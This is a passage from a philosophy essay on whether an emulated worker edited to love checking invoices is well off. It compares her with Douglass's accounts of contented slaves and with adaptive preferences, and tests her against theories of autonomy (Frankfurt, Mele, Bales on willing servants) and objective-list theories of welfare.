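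This position is coherent but hard to test, because any strong intuition that a satisfied person is badly off can be explained as a judgement on one of the other scales. The sister can reply that she is sorry for Mira's sake that Mira has no friends, which sounds like a judgement about welfare. She isn't sorry that Mira's life is undistinguished, since the choir was never distinguished either. Heathwood also suspected in 2005 that the simple theory was false, but because it counts desires about matters too remote to affect a person's life, such as a wish that a stranger once met on a train will recover.

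Paul Forrester's *The desire machine* (2024) describes an extreme case, a machine that performs minor neurosurgery to make you want everything that actually happens. You come out with no frustrated desires, so the simple theory implies that you should go in. In an archived draft of the paper, Forrester adds that you would lose any motive to change anything and sink into lethargy. Mira is better placed than that, since she still has something to do and can fail at it. But the edit, like the machine, fits a person's wants to what she is going to get.

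Forrester sees why desire theorists are tempted to judge such changes by the wants a person ends up with. If we judged them by the wants she started with, nearly every change would count as a mistake, including a child's loss of the desire to be an astronaut. He considers requiring that new wants grow coherently out of old ones, which Mira's clearly did not, but rejects this for two reasons. An adult's desires don't grow coherently out of a five-year-old's either, and the requirement would show only that someone shouldn't enter the machine, not that she is worse off inside it.

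Forrester himself proposes that satisfying a desire does a person more good the more fitting the desire is, meaning the more its object deserves to be wanted. If Mira's old wants keep their full weight, the edit is a loss for her when her desire for invoices has a weight below one half, because its 20 points then count for less than 10. Forrester accepts that this gives up the pure form of the theory, in which only a person's own wants decide what is good for her. He adds that fitting desires can differ between creatures, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner. A defender of the firm could use this to argue that wanting invoices is fitting for the kind of mind Mira now has.

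## Does the happy slave show that satisfied desires are not enough?

A desire theorist who won't rank wants by how fitting they are has to say that edited Mira is well off for as long as the invoices keep coming. Critics usually press this kind of objection with a human example, a slave who has come to want only what his master allows him. They argue as follows:

1. The contented slave gets what he wants.
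2. If a desire theory of welfare is true, anyone who gets what he wants is well off.
3. The contented slave is not well off.
4. So desire theories of welfare are false.

The conclusion follows, so a desire theorist has to reject one of the premises. The claim about what the theory implies needs care, because someone who gets everything he wants doesn't always score high. Suppose the slave wants his meals, his Sunday rest and his master's approval, and gets all three. These desires have a total strength of 15. Heathwood's simple theory subtracts frustrated desire from satisfied desire, so the slave scores 15. A free man with 45 points of satisfied desire and 15 of frustrated desire scores 30, so the theory doesn't imply that the slave is as well off as he could be. But a free man with 40 points satisfied and 35 frustrated scores 5, and the theory then implies that the slave is better off than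 this free man, which critics find incredible.

### What slaves said about their condition

Whether contented slaves got what they wanted is partly a question of history. *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) describes what masters in Maryland did to make their slaves contented, and why slaves claimed to be so. In Chapter III, Douglass tells of a Colonel Lloyd, who reputedly owned a thousand slaves and didn't know them all by sight. Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whether the colonel treated him well. The man, who didn't recognise him, said no, the colonel worked him too hard. Two or three weeks later, the man's overseer told him that the colonel was selling him to a Georgia trader because he had found fault with his master, and he never saw his family again.

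Partly because of such cases, slaves who were asked about their condition "almost universally say they are contented". Masters also sent spies among them to find out what they thought. People often asked Douglass whether he had a kind master, and he couldn't remember ever saying no. He didn't think this was quite a lie, because he judged kindness by the standard of the slaveholders around him. Some slaves also took pride in their masters. Lloyd's slaves quarrelled and even fought with a neighbour's slaves over whose master was better, though both groups cursed their masters at other times. So a slave who called himself contented might have been hiding the truth, comparing his master with worse ones, or boasting, and none of these means that he had what he wanted.

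Masters also tried to change what slaves wanted. They gave slaves a holiday between Christmas and New Year and encouraged them to spend it drunk, sometimes by betting on who could drink the most whisky. Douglass believed the aim was to disgust slaves with freedom, and that it often worked, since many were rather glad to go back to the fields. If a slave stole molasses, his master might buy a large quantity and make him eat it until he was sick at the mention of it. Edward Covey, a farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves, worked and whipped Douglass for six months until he lost the wish to read and spent his Sundays in a stupor.

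Even then, Douglass had flashes of hope for freedom, and he sometimes thought of killing himself and Covey. His wish to be free grew stronger when his treatment improved, and he was working for the best master he ever had when he decided to escape. From this he concluded that "to make a contented slave, it is necessary to make a thoughtless one", who can no longer see anything wrong with slavery.

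This is one man's account, and he wrote it to help end slavery, but it is first-hand and includes facts that don't help his case, such as the slaves' pride in their masters. If his experience was typical, most slaves who said they were content wanted to be free. A desire theorist can then easily explain why they were badly off, because that desire was unsatisfied.

A philosopher can still stipulate a slave who has truly stopped wanting freedom. But many people who try to imagine him will probably picture someone from Douglass's book, frightened and careful about what he says, so they will be judging a man with many frustrated desires.

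### Badly treated and badly off

Much of the resistance to calling the happy slave well off comes from the wrongs done to him. His master takes his earnings and may beat or sell him. A desire theorist can condemn these wrongs as strongly as anyone and still deny that they make the slave's life go badly.

We can separate the two judgements by imagining a castaway who lives exactly as the contented slave does. He hoes from dawn to dusk, eats the same food, has the same few wishes and gets what he wishes for, but nobody put him on the island and nobody profits from his work. If we think that the castaway is doing well and the slave isn't, we are probably reacting to the master. The argument against desire theories needs the judgement that both are badly off, which implies that this sort of life lacks something whether or not anyone is to blame. Many people would probably pity the castaway, though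 less than they pity the slave. If so, only part of their reaction to the slave counts against desire theories.

The slave is also less secure than the castaway. He could suddenly lose his contentment, as the man on the road did, if his master fell into debt or lost his temper, and a desire theorist can count that risk against his prospects. But if the master never sells or beats him, the risk never frustrates any of his desires.

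### The fox and the grapes

Some critics look instead at how the slave came to be content. They compare him to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, called this adaptive preference, in which a person's wants adjust to what is available. The fox doesn't choose or notice the adjustment, and he would jump for the grapes if they came within reach.

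Elster objected to utilitarianism as a way of deciding what people should get. On a utilitarian view, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them, so his low opinion can't justify keeping them from him. If people's wants adapted completely to whatever they had, every arrangement would satisfy them, and their satisfaction would be no reason to prefer one to another.

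The pump firm is in almost exactly this position. It could have edited Mira to love filing, or counting pumps, and she might have been just as keen, so her enthusiasm for invoices can't explain why it was right to give her invoices. This is a good reply to a firm that defends the edit by pointing to her satisfaction, but it doesn't show that she is badly off, because she could be well off under an arrangement that her welfare doesn't justify.

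Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately shape their own characters, which he called character planning. A runner with a ruined knee may set out to enjoy swimming, knowing why, and Stoics and Buddhists have recommended something similar for desires in general. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argued that the two differ in their results, because only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit and has learned nothing new about these grapes. By this standard edited Mira looks more like the runner, since her few preferences fit together, although the firm did the planning without her.

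### People who stop complaining

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum took up the idea of adaptation because poor people often stop complaining about conditions that anyone would call bad. Sen cited a health survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Only about one widow in forty did, although widows were an especially deprived group.

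Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum argues that habit, fear, low expectations and unjust conditions can distort what people want, even for their own lives, so a government shouldn't base its principles on those wishes. She defends the capability approach partly for this reason.

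H. E. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that most of these women ever preferred their bad conditions. She distinguishes desiring something, in the sense of craving it, from preferring it. To prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it, given the relevant information, even without craving it. When dieting, Baber no longer craves bread and cheese and walks past them in the supermarket, but she would choose them at once if they weren't fattening. She thinks the fox in the sour grapes fable preferred the grapes all along and deceived himself about it.

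Baber reads Nussbaum's own examples the same way. Jayamma hauled bricks at a kiln for low pay and didn't waste time being angry, because nobody like her got anything better. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Baber, she most preferred a home without beatings, then a home with occasional beatings, then no home and no beatings. She took the middle option because she believed, reasonably but wrongly, that the best one was unavailable. When her family took her back, she left him. On Baber's account, she had wanted the same thing throughout, and a theory that measures welfare by preferences can explain why she was badly off with him and better off after leaving.

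Baber's evidence is weaker than she suggests, because people who take a better option once they see it may have wanted it all along or may have learned to want it. Her view that they wanted it all along is much more plausible for clean water, since nobody in Nussbaum's account claims to have liked dirty water, than for a fair share of the family income, which a woman brought up to eat last may not have wanted. Baber also treats whatever a person would choose if well informed as a preference, even if the idea has never occurred to that person, so a later change of mind rarely counts as evidence against Baber's view.

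Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. In 1973 a robber held several employees of a Stockholm bank hostage in its vault. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, telephoned the prime minister and begged him to let her leave with the kidnappers, and she later became friends with one of them. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages weren't eager to be rescued. Baber thinks such cases are rare, but edited Mira was designed to be one. Mira knows she could go back to the choir and doesn't want to.

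### What is wrong with adapting?

Adaptation is often sensible. A woman who can't afford to leave her home town may come to love it, and few people would call that love worthless because she had no choice. Donald Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can identify the others by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. The woman's love of her town passes if she would endorse it. Douglass's contented slave would probably fail, because in Douglass's experience reflection destroyed contentment. Edited Mira passes easily, but she reflects with a mind that the firm altered.

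Dale Dorsey goes further and argues that if there is something bad about a preference that adapted to circumstances, something other than the adaptation must explain it. The firm could have found an accountant in its library of scans who always loved invoices and never cared for choirs. If her life is as poor as Mira's, the origin of Mira's wants isn't what makes Mira's life poor. If her life is better, the difference must come from something more specific than adaptation, such as what Mira lost or who changed her.

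Rosa Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and good for her from another. After a transforming experience, the things a person has adapted to may now be better for her than the alternatives, even though it would have been better for her earlier self to avoid the experience. Terlazzo thinks this holds on all the widely defended accounts of well-being. So the edit could have been bad for the Mira who went to choir practice, even if invoices are good for her now.

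Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) rejects the common view that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. Khader thinks this view misdescribes these people and encourages outsiders to push them into abandoning their values. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this criticism misguided and oversensitive. Khader's own account is perfectionist, meaning it appeals to a standard of human flourishing that doesn't depend on what people prefer. Roughly, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones.

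This account fits Vasanti well and Mira badly, because no improvement in Mira's conditions would change her mind. It also can't support the argument against desire theories on its own. A desire theorist who doubts that anything is good for people except what they want will also doubt that there is a standard of flourishing that the slave fails to meet.

### Mira beside the slave

| | Slaves in Douglass's account | Vasanti before she left | Edited Mira |
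|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted options | Yes, by law and violence | Yes, as far as she knew | No, she may stop work at no cost |
| Buried contrary wish | Usually a wish to be free | A wish for a home without beatings | None |
| Fear | Of whipping and sale | Of destitution | None |
| Ignorance | Masters hindered reading and gave a false taste of freedom | Of her family's willingness to take her back | She knows about the edit and remembers the choir |
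| A better option appears | Douglass planned an escape | She left | She stays |

A desire theorist could use any of the first four rows to explain why the slave was badly off, and none of them applies to Mira. Strictly speaking, Mira's love of invoices isn't an adaptive preference, since the firm didn't shut the choir and wait for her to stop caring. It would be closer to one if the firm had planned to make her check invoices all day anyway and had edited her so that she wouldn't mind, though even then, unlike the fox, she wouldn't have adjusted her own desires.

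Two objections still hold after the comparison. Elster's is that contentment can't justify the arrangement that produced it. This applies more clearly to the firm than to most slaveholders, whose efforts to produce contentment often failed. The second is that Mira's life is worse than her old one, although more of what she wants comes true. This objection does concern welfare, but in her case it can't rest on fear, ignorance or suppressed longing. It depends on believing either that friends and music were good for her apart from her wanting them, or that the wants she lost still count. Someone who already believes either has a reason to reject the simple desire theory. The happy slave adds little to that reason, because most of what makes his case dreadful is missing from hers.

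### Could anyone take her word for it?

The comparison assumes that Mira is as content as she seems. An inspector visiting a real firm couldn't assume this about a worker, and would probably begin by asking her.

An answer is good evidence only if the person would have answered differently had the facts been different. Suppose 200 of Lloyd's thousand slaves were truly contented and said so, and 760 of the other 800 said the same out of fear. Then about 21% of the 960 who claimed to be contented really were. An inspector who started with an estimate of 20% would have learned almost nothing from a slave's claim to be contented.

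An edit can cause the same problem without any fear. Suppose engineers try a hundred edits, and only fifty make the worker enjoy invoices. Of the fifty failures, 45 also change how she describes her feelings, so she calls herself happy anyway. If the engineers test the edits by asking her, they will discard the five that leave her complaining and keep 95, nearly half of which are failures. Douglass describes a cruder version of this selection. Rigby Hopkins, a minister who lived near one of Douglass's masters, whipped slaves for looking dissatisfied, which would have taught them to look satisfied.

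Mira's true feelings may be harder to learn than those of Lloyd's slaves. The slaves knew what they were hiding, and a trusted friend could have learned the truth. If the edit changed how Mira judges her own feelings, she could be sincere but wrong about them even in private. Her staying at work doesn't settle the matter either, because craving alone would keep her there.

Investigators could do better by examining the edit itself. If it left alone the processes by which she notices and reports her feelings, her reports would be about as reliable as they were before. They could also compare what happens in her simulated brain while she checks invoices with what happened during choir practice. Both methods would require a much better understanding of brains than anyone has now, and access that a firm might not want to give. The firm saves money if she is contented and avoids trouble if she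 only says she is, so it has little reason to pay for a test that could tell the difference.

None of this is evidence that Mira is unhappy. But if she complains, an inspector should give the complaint far more weight than her cheerful reports, because both the edit and the firm's interests make her less likely to complain.

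## Does it matter that someone else installed her desires?

Even if investigators examine the edit and find that Mira's love of invoices is exactly what it seems to be, a critic can still object that the love isn't really hers, because an engineer put it there overnight. This objection is about autonomy, which Bales describes as governing oneself rather than having one's actions and desires imposed from outside. Mira may leave whenever she likes, so if she lacks autonomy, the problem must be with her desires.

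Whether a desire is her own is a separate question from whether her life goes worse if it isn't. Under structural theories, whether the desire is her own depends only on how the parts of her mind now fit together, while under historical theories it also depends on how she came to have the desire.

### Wanting to want invoices

The classic structural account is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict may crave a drug and wish he didn't, while another craves it just as badly and is glad of the craving. Frankfurt thought the glad addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself, and the reluctant addict does not. Gerald Dworkin had already argued something similar in *Acting Freely* (1970), where he said that someone acts freely if she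 doesn't mind acting for the reasons that move her.

Edited Mira passes this test. She wants to check invoices and, on reflection, is happy to want this. Started Mira passes for the same reason, and so would a Mira who had asked for the edit. Mira would fail only if a careless edit made her love invoices but left her wishing that she still cared about her friends. She would then be like the reluctant addict, but the engineers could fix that by editing out the wish as well. It would be strange if a second unauthorised edit gave her back the autonomy that the first had taken. Frankfurt later accepted results of this sort, holding that once a person identifies with a desire, it makes no difference how she came to do so.

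### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) contains a well-known case against that view. As Bales retells it, Ann and Beth are graduate students, and Beth is thriving but less industrious than Ann. The dean of their department can't bear this, so he hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin, at least in the relevant respects. Their minds now have the same structure, so a structural theory has to treat them alike. But most people think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's autonomy, even though the only relevant difference between them is their histories.

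Mele explains the difference by separating influences that merely cause a desire from those that compel it. An influence compels an existing person if it bypasses her capacities for controlling her own mental life and leaves her with a desire that she is practically unable to shed, meaning that she lacks the psychological resources to weaken it much. Ann presumably had many chances to grow tired of hard work, or to decide that it wasn't worth the trouble, and Beth had none.

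If Mira did not ask for the edit, she is in Beth's position. The edit bypassed every means she had of making up her mind, and none of her other wants is strong enough to weaken the new one. If she did ask for it, she used those means in asking, and Mele makes an exception for compulsion that a person arranges for herself. The request would have to be genuine, though, and it would be poor evidence of self-government if the firm had told her that she would otherwise spend her days checking invoices and hating them.

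John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a different test, which is whether the person would have resisted the development of the desire if she had attended to it while thinking clearly and without deceiving herself. A woman who drifts into a love of gardening passes, even if she never noticed it happening. Edited Mira fails, because if she had watched the engineers at work, she would have begged them to stop. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman puts more weight on whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when she reflects on its history. Edited Mira knows the history of her desire and does not feel alienated from it. Christman requires that nothing distort this reflection, but it is hard to say whether anything distorts hers, since the edit changed only what she cares about and left her reasoning intact.

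| Test | Edited Mira | Started Mira | Mira who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she endorse the desire? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mele: is she free of compulsion? | No | Probably not | Yes, if the request was genuine |
| Christman (1991): would she have let it develop? | No | Nobody was there to object, unless the accountant counts | Yes |
| Christman (2009): is she at peace with its origin? | Apparently | Apparently | Yes |

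What Mele's view implies about Started Mira depends on what he says about creation. According to Bales, Mele discusses such cases only briefly but seems to hold that a being can be compelled from the start if it comes into existence with desires it can't shed.

### Bales's argument about willing servants

Bales wrote *Against Willing Servitude* about beings like started Mira. His servants come into existence already wanting to serve, and he sets aside brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires. His main argument goes roughly as follows:

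1. A person's autonomy depends partly on her relations with other people and partly on how she came to have her desires.
2. A willing servant's desires all derive from somebody else's.
3. A being with only derivative desires lacks self-respect, and whoever creates such a being shows disrespect for its agency.
4. Both the lack of self-respect and the disrespectful influence impair autonomy.
5. So creating willing servants impairs their autonomy.

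Bales supports the first premise with the examples of slavery and of Ann and Beth. He thinks nobody can explain slavery as a loss of autonomy without mentioning the slaveholder. He admits that both halves of the premise are controversial and doesn't try to settle the matter, so a follower of Frankfurt could reject the argument at this premise.

The second premise is about what the servant wants. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to drive because a human wants to be somewhere else. Bales doubts that anyone governs herself if she always checks what another person desires and then sets out to satisfy it. For the third premise, he says that self-respect requires both believing that one matters and responding to that fact, and that a servant whose reasons all come from its master's wishes doesn't respond to it. He draws on Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to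 her husband in everything.

The fourth premise must distinguish disrespectful influence from an ordinary upbringing. Otherwise, either hypnosis would be harmless or nobody would be autonomous. Bales finds Mele's idea of compulsion plausible, but prefers to say that an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it disrespects her agency. Physical laws also helped to shape us, but that doesn't matter because they can't disrespect anyone. He treats the conclusion as a strong reason against creating willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh it.

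Mira, though, loves invoices, not obedience. Suppose the pump firm's owner loses interest in invoices and wants the warehouse plans redrawn. A servant who loves obeying him would drop the invoices without regret, but Mira would be bereft. Her desire serves the firm but doesn't change with the firm's wishes, so the second premise is false of her, and the charge that she lacks self-respect loses its main support.

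Bales says much of his case still applies to workers like her. He thinks a person's autonomy is impaired if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, whatever the desires are, and Started Mira has hers for that reason. But this claim is harder to defend without the second premise, because his account of how creators show disrespect depends mostly on derivative desires. Without such desires, the disrespect has to come from the firm's motive alone.

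Mele's account gives firmer support, since it applies whatever the unsheddable desire is for. It also suggests a remedy. People probably have some unsheddable desires too, such as the desire for food, but these are only part of a rich mental life. Bales infers that a worker designed to enjoy serving need not lose her autonomy if she also has plenty of desires that she could drop or that developed later. An emulation who loved invoices and kept her choir evenings might do well enough by this standard, but Mira has little besides the invoices. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) adds that creators of willing servants may wrong them by giving them no opportunity to reflect on and modify their values. Started Mira can reflect as well as anyone, but the edit left her few other desires to weigh against her love of invoices.

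Bales worries that he may be judging other minds by human ones. Perhaps autonomy matters only because of something in human psychology or culture, or perhaps other minds need something different to be autonomous. He doubts this, because he thinks a certain kind of agency calls for respect wherever it occurs. The worry is smaller for Mira, whose mind is a copy of a human one, but it remains because the edit may have altered the part of her that would have objected.

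### Evolution, parents and engineers

Everyone has desires they didn't choose. Evolution made people like sugar, and parents who take a child to church every week are trying to give her a particular faith. Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argued that it could be permissible to create beings who want to do the jobs people find unpleasant. He points out that humans enjoy dried leaves in hot water, and that a robot's love of freshly laundered clothes would be no more arbitrary.

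Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that builds people to order. Suppose that after hundreds of millions of years, natural selection has produced humans born with a much stronger love of art or science than ours. It would be odd to call them less autonomous than we are. But the machine could build a molecular duplicate of one of them today. If the evolved person is autonomous and the duplicate isn't, then autonomy depends on how someone came into existence, even when the results are identical. Petersen finds this hard to accept. He thinks the same reasoning covers a person who loves laundry, since someone who strongly desires to wash clothes should be as autonomous as someone who desires equally strongly to sculpt.

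A historical theorist will accept that two physically identical people can differ in freedom because of their histories, which Petersen finds hard to accept. A perfect forgery of a banknote might match a genuine one molecule for molecule, but its origin still makes it a forgery. Petersen could reply that banknotes depend on convention, whereas freedom ought to be a fact about the person. The example of Ann and Beth doesn't settle this, because Beth had a character to lose and Petersen's duplicate didn't. Petersen suspects that people who object to designed persons are confusing them with brainwashed ones.

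Petersen calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that she would have opposed, so the firm can't use his argument to defend what it did to edited Mira. The argument may not cover started Mira either, because Petersen defends only minds designed from scratch, and the firm began with an accountant's mind and removed most of what the accountant cared about.

Petersen also offers Kantians a dilemma. If a being made to love laundry can be autonomous, we respect its autonomy by letting it do the laundry. If it can't, using it wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine. The dilemma leaves out a being whose autonomy its maker has damaged, which is how Bales would describe started Mira.

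The philosopher Maciej Musiał replied to Petersen in 2017 that parents and engineers differ in a way that matters. John Danaher sets out Musiał's argument, which draws on Jürgen Habermas's criticism of eugenics, in *The Ethics of Designing People* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019). A child can answer back when her parents press their hopes on her, and she may reject those hopes or come to share them, whereas a designed person finds them already built in. Danaher uses his own height as an example. He is shorter than he would like, but his height is a result of genetic chance. If somebody had chosen it, he would be living with that person's intention. Bales takes Musiał to hold that intentionally selecting someone's desires before she exists is enough to impair her autonomy.

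Musiał would apparently have to object just as much if the pump firm had copied an accountant because she already loved invoices, since the firm would still have selected the copy's desires before the copy existed. He would have no complaint if the firm had edited the scan at random and happened to produce started Mira. Danaher reports Musiał's suggestion that the only ethical way to create an artificial person may be to specify none of her features, but it is hard to see how leaving them to chance would benefit her.

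Danaher also argues that evolution and upbringing shape people's desires whether or not anyone intended the result, and that a desire isn't more one's own just because no identifiable person caused it. He concedes that someone might be disturbed to learn that her maker had designed her to do the ironing. But he thinks the problem goes away if the designer aims only to create a person with greater powers of thought, who will decide for herself how to live. He adds that if engineers can install a desire, they can probably remove it, so a designed person who disliked her purpose could have herself reprogrammed. This last point doesn't help Mira much. The engineers could remove her love of invoices in a night, but their edit keeps her from wanting them to.

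Alexander Pruss (2026) goes further than Musiał. He argues on his blog that we have no right to impose any purpose on a person, so making a person to serve our purposes treats them as a mere means, even if our only purpose is for them to live their own free life. Petersen denies that designed workers are mere means, since they pursue permissible ends of their own while serving ours. Pruss's claim also seems too strong, because many parents have a child in the hope that she will live her own life, and they do not seem to wrong her.

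Bales's position lies between Petersen's and Musiał's. He doubts that he would be any less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suspects that a designed being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue them. Started Mira meets neither condition, because the firm chose her goal to get its invoices checked and left her almost nothing to decide. Bales's view seems the best of the three because it distinguishes a parent who hopes that a child will love music from one who trains a child to win prizes for the parent's sake, although both have intentions for the child.

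### A mind with no past

Suppose a power surge corrupts a stored scan of the accountant and, by chance, makes it identical to the file from which Mira was started. Somebody runs it by mistake. The resulting person loves invoices and wants little else, but nobody intended her to.

Frankfurt would call her autonomous, as he would the others. Bales's test also counts her as autonomous, but because a power surge can't show disrespect. On Mele's account, as Bales reads it, she is no more autonomous than started Mira, because she came into existence with a desire she can't shed. The two historical theories give different answers because Bales's test requires that someone showed her disrespect in giving her the desire, while Mele's account requires only that the desire bypassed her control.

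A stricter historical theory might require that the worker has weighed her desires and kept them. A newly created adult could not then be autonomous at first, even if she had wide interests and excellent judgement and was free to revise all her desires. That seems too harsh, so a historical theorist does better to require only that a person's past contain nothing of the wrong sort.

### Is it worse for her?

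In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner defines a person as well off if she is satisfied with her life and her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. The autonomy requirement addresses the case of people whom oppression has taught to be content with very little. Mira's satisfaction is informed, since she knows about the edit and remembers the choir, but it isn't autonomous if a historical theory of autonomy is right.

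It doesn't follow that she is badly off. Sumner treats a person's verdict on her own life as authoritative unless there is reason to doubt that it is really hers. The edit gives us reason to doubt Mira's verdict, but it doesn't supply another one. Before the edit she would have been appalled, but she would have been judging a life she had never lived. Started Mira has never had an autonomous opinion of her life. Sumner's theory therefore seems to leave Mira's welfare undetermined in both cases, which is awkward for a theory of welfare, though the question may have no definite answer here.

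Bales gives a more definite answer, because he regards autonomy as "a central good of a life well lived". On his view, Mira lacks something important however much she enjoys herself. He also suggests that making a servant happy about its servitude may be a further harm, because happiness is an unfitting response to impaired autonomy. His evidence comes from slaves, people manipulated by hypnosis, and Hill's deferential wife. But a slave loses far more than autonomy, so that case doesn't show how much of the harm comes from losing autonomy alone.

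Petersen thinks the best version of the Kantian objection is that a life spent on laundry is less autonomous than one spent on a wide range of ends such as wisdom and friendship. He argues that this amounts to the utilitarian complaint that a life of laundry is relatively unfulfilling. If he is right, a critic who has already counted the loss of Mira's friends and music shouldn't subtract anything more for her reduced autonomy.

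Others think that autonomy bears on how we may treat people, whether or not it affects how well their lives go. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, objects to creating servile AI persons even if they serve with the utmost pleasure and satisfaction, so his objection doesn't depend on their being badly off. One of Bales's own examples also supports this view. A husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. Bales thinks this can be wrong because it impairs her autonomy, even if it leaves her no worse off on balance. One natural reading is that the husband wronged her but her evening went no worse. Bales could instead say that she did lose something and the healthier meal made up for it, but that reading is no more natural.

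Suppose the accountant's sister first hears that an engineer made Mira stop caring about her friends, then learns that a power surge did it. She would stop being angry with the firm, but she probably wouldn't feel any less sorry for Mira. If so, the firm's motive matters to how it treated Mira but not to how well her life goes. That counts against including all of Bales's relational idea of autonomy in welfare.

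The surge case doesn't count against Mele's idea, because the surge bypassed Mira's control as completely as the engineer did. Comparing edited Mira with the Mira who asked for the edit does bear on it. From the next morning on, the two have the same thoughts and check the same invoices, but only the Mira who asked had a say in what she would come to love. Many people would think her better off for that. It is harder to believe that having had a say is worth more to her than the 22 points of pleasure a day that edited Mira gained, especially since neither of them ever thinks about it.

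## Is she missing goods that she does not want?

Anyone who thinks edited Mira is worse off because she had no say in the edit, even though she never thinks about it, already believes that something can be good for a person who doesn't care about it. Objective-list theorists believe this about several things. On their view, losing her friends could be bad for Mira even though she never misses them.

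In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Guy Fletcher compares an objective-list theory to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions without explaining what makes them wrong. Desire theorists explain what makes things good for a person but don't list them. On this way of sorting theories, hedonists also have a list of goods, but it contains only pleasure.

The longer lists partly overlap. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), the legal philosopher John Finnis names life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Parfit's examples are moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. Hurka, in *The Best Things in Life* (2011), discusses pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and love. Fletcher proposes achievement,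 friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

The choice of list matters a great deal for Mira. Pleasure, which she has in abundance, isn't on Finnis's list or among Parfit's examples. In *The Desirability of the Good* (2025), Massimo Reichlin doubts that it belongs on any list, because pleasure generally doesn't satisfy people for long. Mira's does, so his reason doesn't apply to her. Parfit's examples of bad things include being manipulated, which would count against edited Mira's well-being however much she enjoyed the result.

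### Mira on Fletcher's list

Fletcher's list is the most favorable to Mira, since it includes both pleasure and happiness. She might score 10 out of 10 for pleasure. Fletcher leaves the nature of each good to further inquiry, but Mira would do well on most accounts of happiness, because she is cheerful all day and would say she was satisfied with her life if someone asked.

She scores 0 for friendship. Her two old friends may still be fond of her and defend her when others call her a zombie, but she feels nothing for them, and friendship has to be mutual. The score would be higher if the edit had removed only her wish for company and left her affection, as with someone who loves an old friend but never gets round to visiting.

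We can't tell from the description of the edit whether it left her self-respect intact. Suppose the firm moves her to slower, cheaper hardware without telling her. If she protests that nobody should treat her like that, her self-respect is intact. If she objects only because she will process fewer invoices, it probably isn't.

Mira may also lack some virtues. She is honest and careful, but she may not be kind. If a friend rang to say that his wife had died, kindness would require her to stop work and listen, whether or not she enjoyed his company. An edit that made her love invoices above everything might lead her to ask him to wait until she had finished the batch. An engineer who cared about Mira's welfare would want to test for this before running her.

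Knowledge isn't on Fletcher's list. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, the real good may be her success in finding out what she wanted to know, or her exercise of an intellectual virtue, so a separate entry would count the same good twice. This hardly matters for most people, but it matters for Mira because she has kept her knowledge and mostly stopped seeking more. The edit left her memory intact, so she still knows tax law, the alto line of several masses and half of Portuguese, and she knows more than most people do about how she came to be as she is. If knowledge is a separate good, all of this still adds to her well-being. On Fletcher's approach she gains little, because she no longer tries to find out anything beyond what her next invoice requires. Brad Hooker's list, in *The Elements of Well-Being* (2015), includes only knowledge of important matters, which would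 exclude most of what she learns at work.

### Can easy work be an achievement?

Achievement is the hardest item to score, because philosophers disagree about whether something easy can be an achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Gwen Bradford summarises her view that an achievement is a difficult, competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be worth anything. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, but the process must be difficult, so someone who goes up by helicopter has hardly achieved anything. Bradford understands difficulty as effort, so what counts as an achievement varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm. Learning to drive is an achievement, but routine driving isn't. She thinks difficulty has value because effort exercises the will, which she regards as a characteristic human capacity.

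Mira's ordinary checks resemble ordinary driving. She is competent and each check has a product, but an accountant needs little effort to compare an invoice with a delivery note. Neither her love of the work nor its monotony disqualifies it as an achievement. Bradford cites difficult hobbies as evidence that people value difficulty for its own sake, and accepts that washing clothes with a basin and washboard would be an achievement, though most people have better ones to pursue. Work that feels easy may also take more effort than it seems to. *Effort and Achievement* (2016), by Hasko von Kriegstein, quotes two writers on sport who say that an absorbed athlete can expend a great deal of effort in a performance that seems spontaneous. If Mira is like that athlete by the sixteenth hour, she may deserve some credit.

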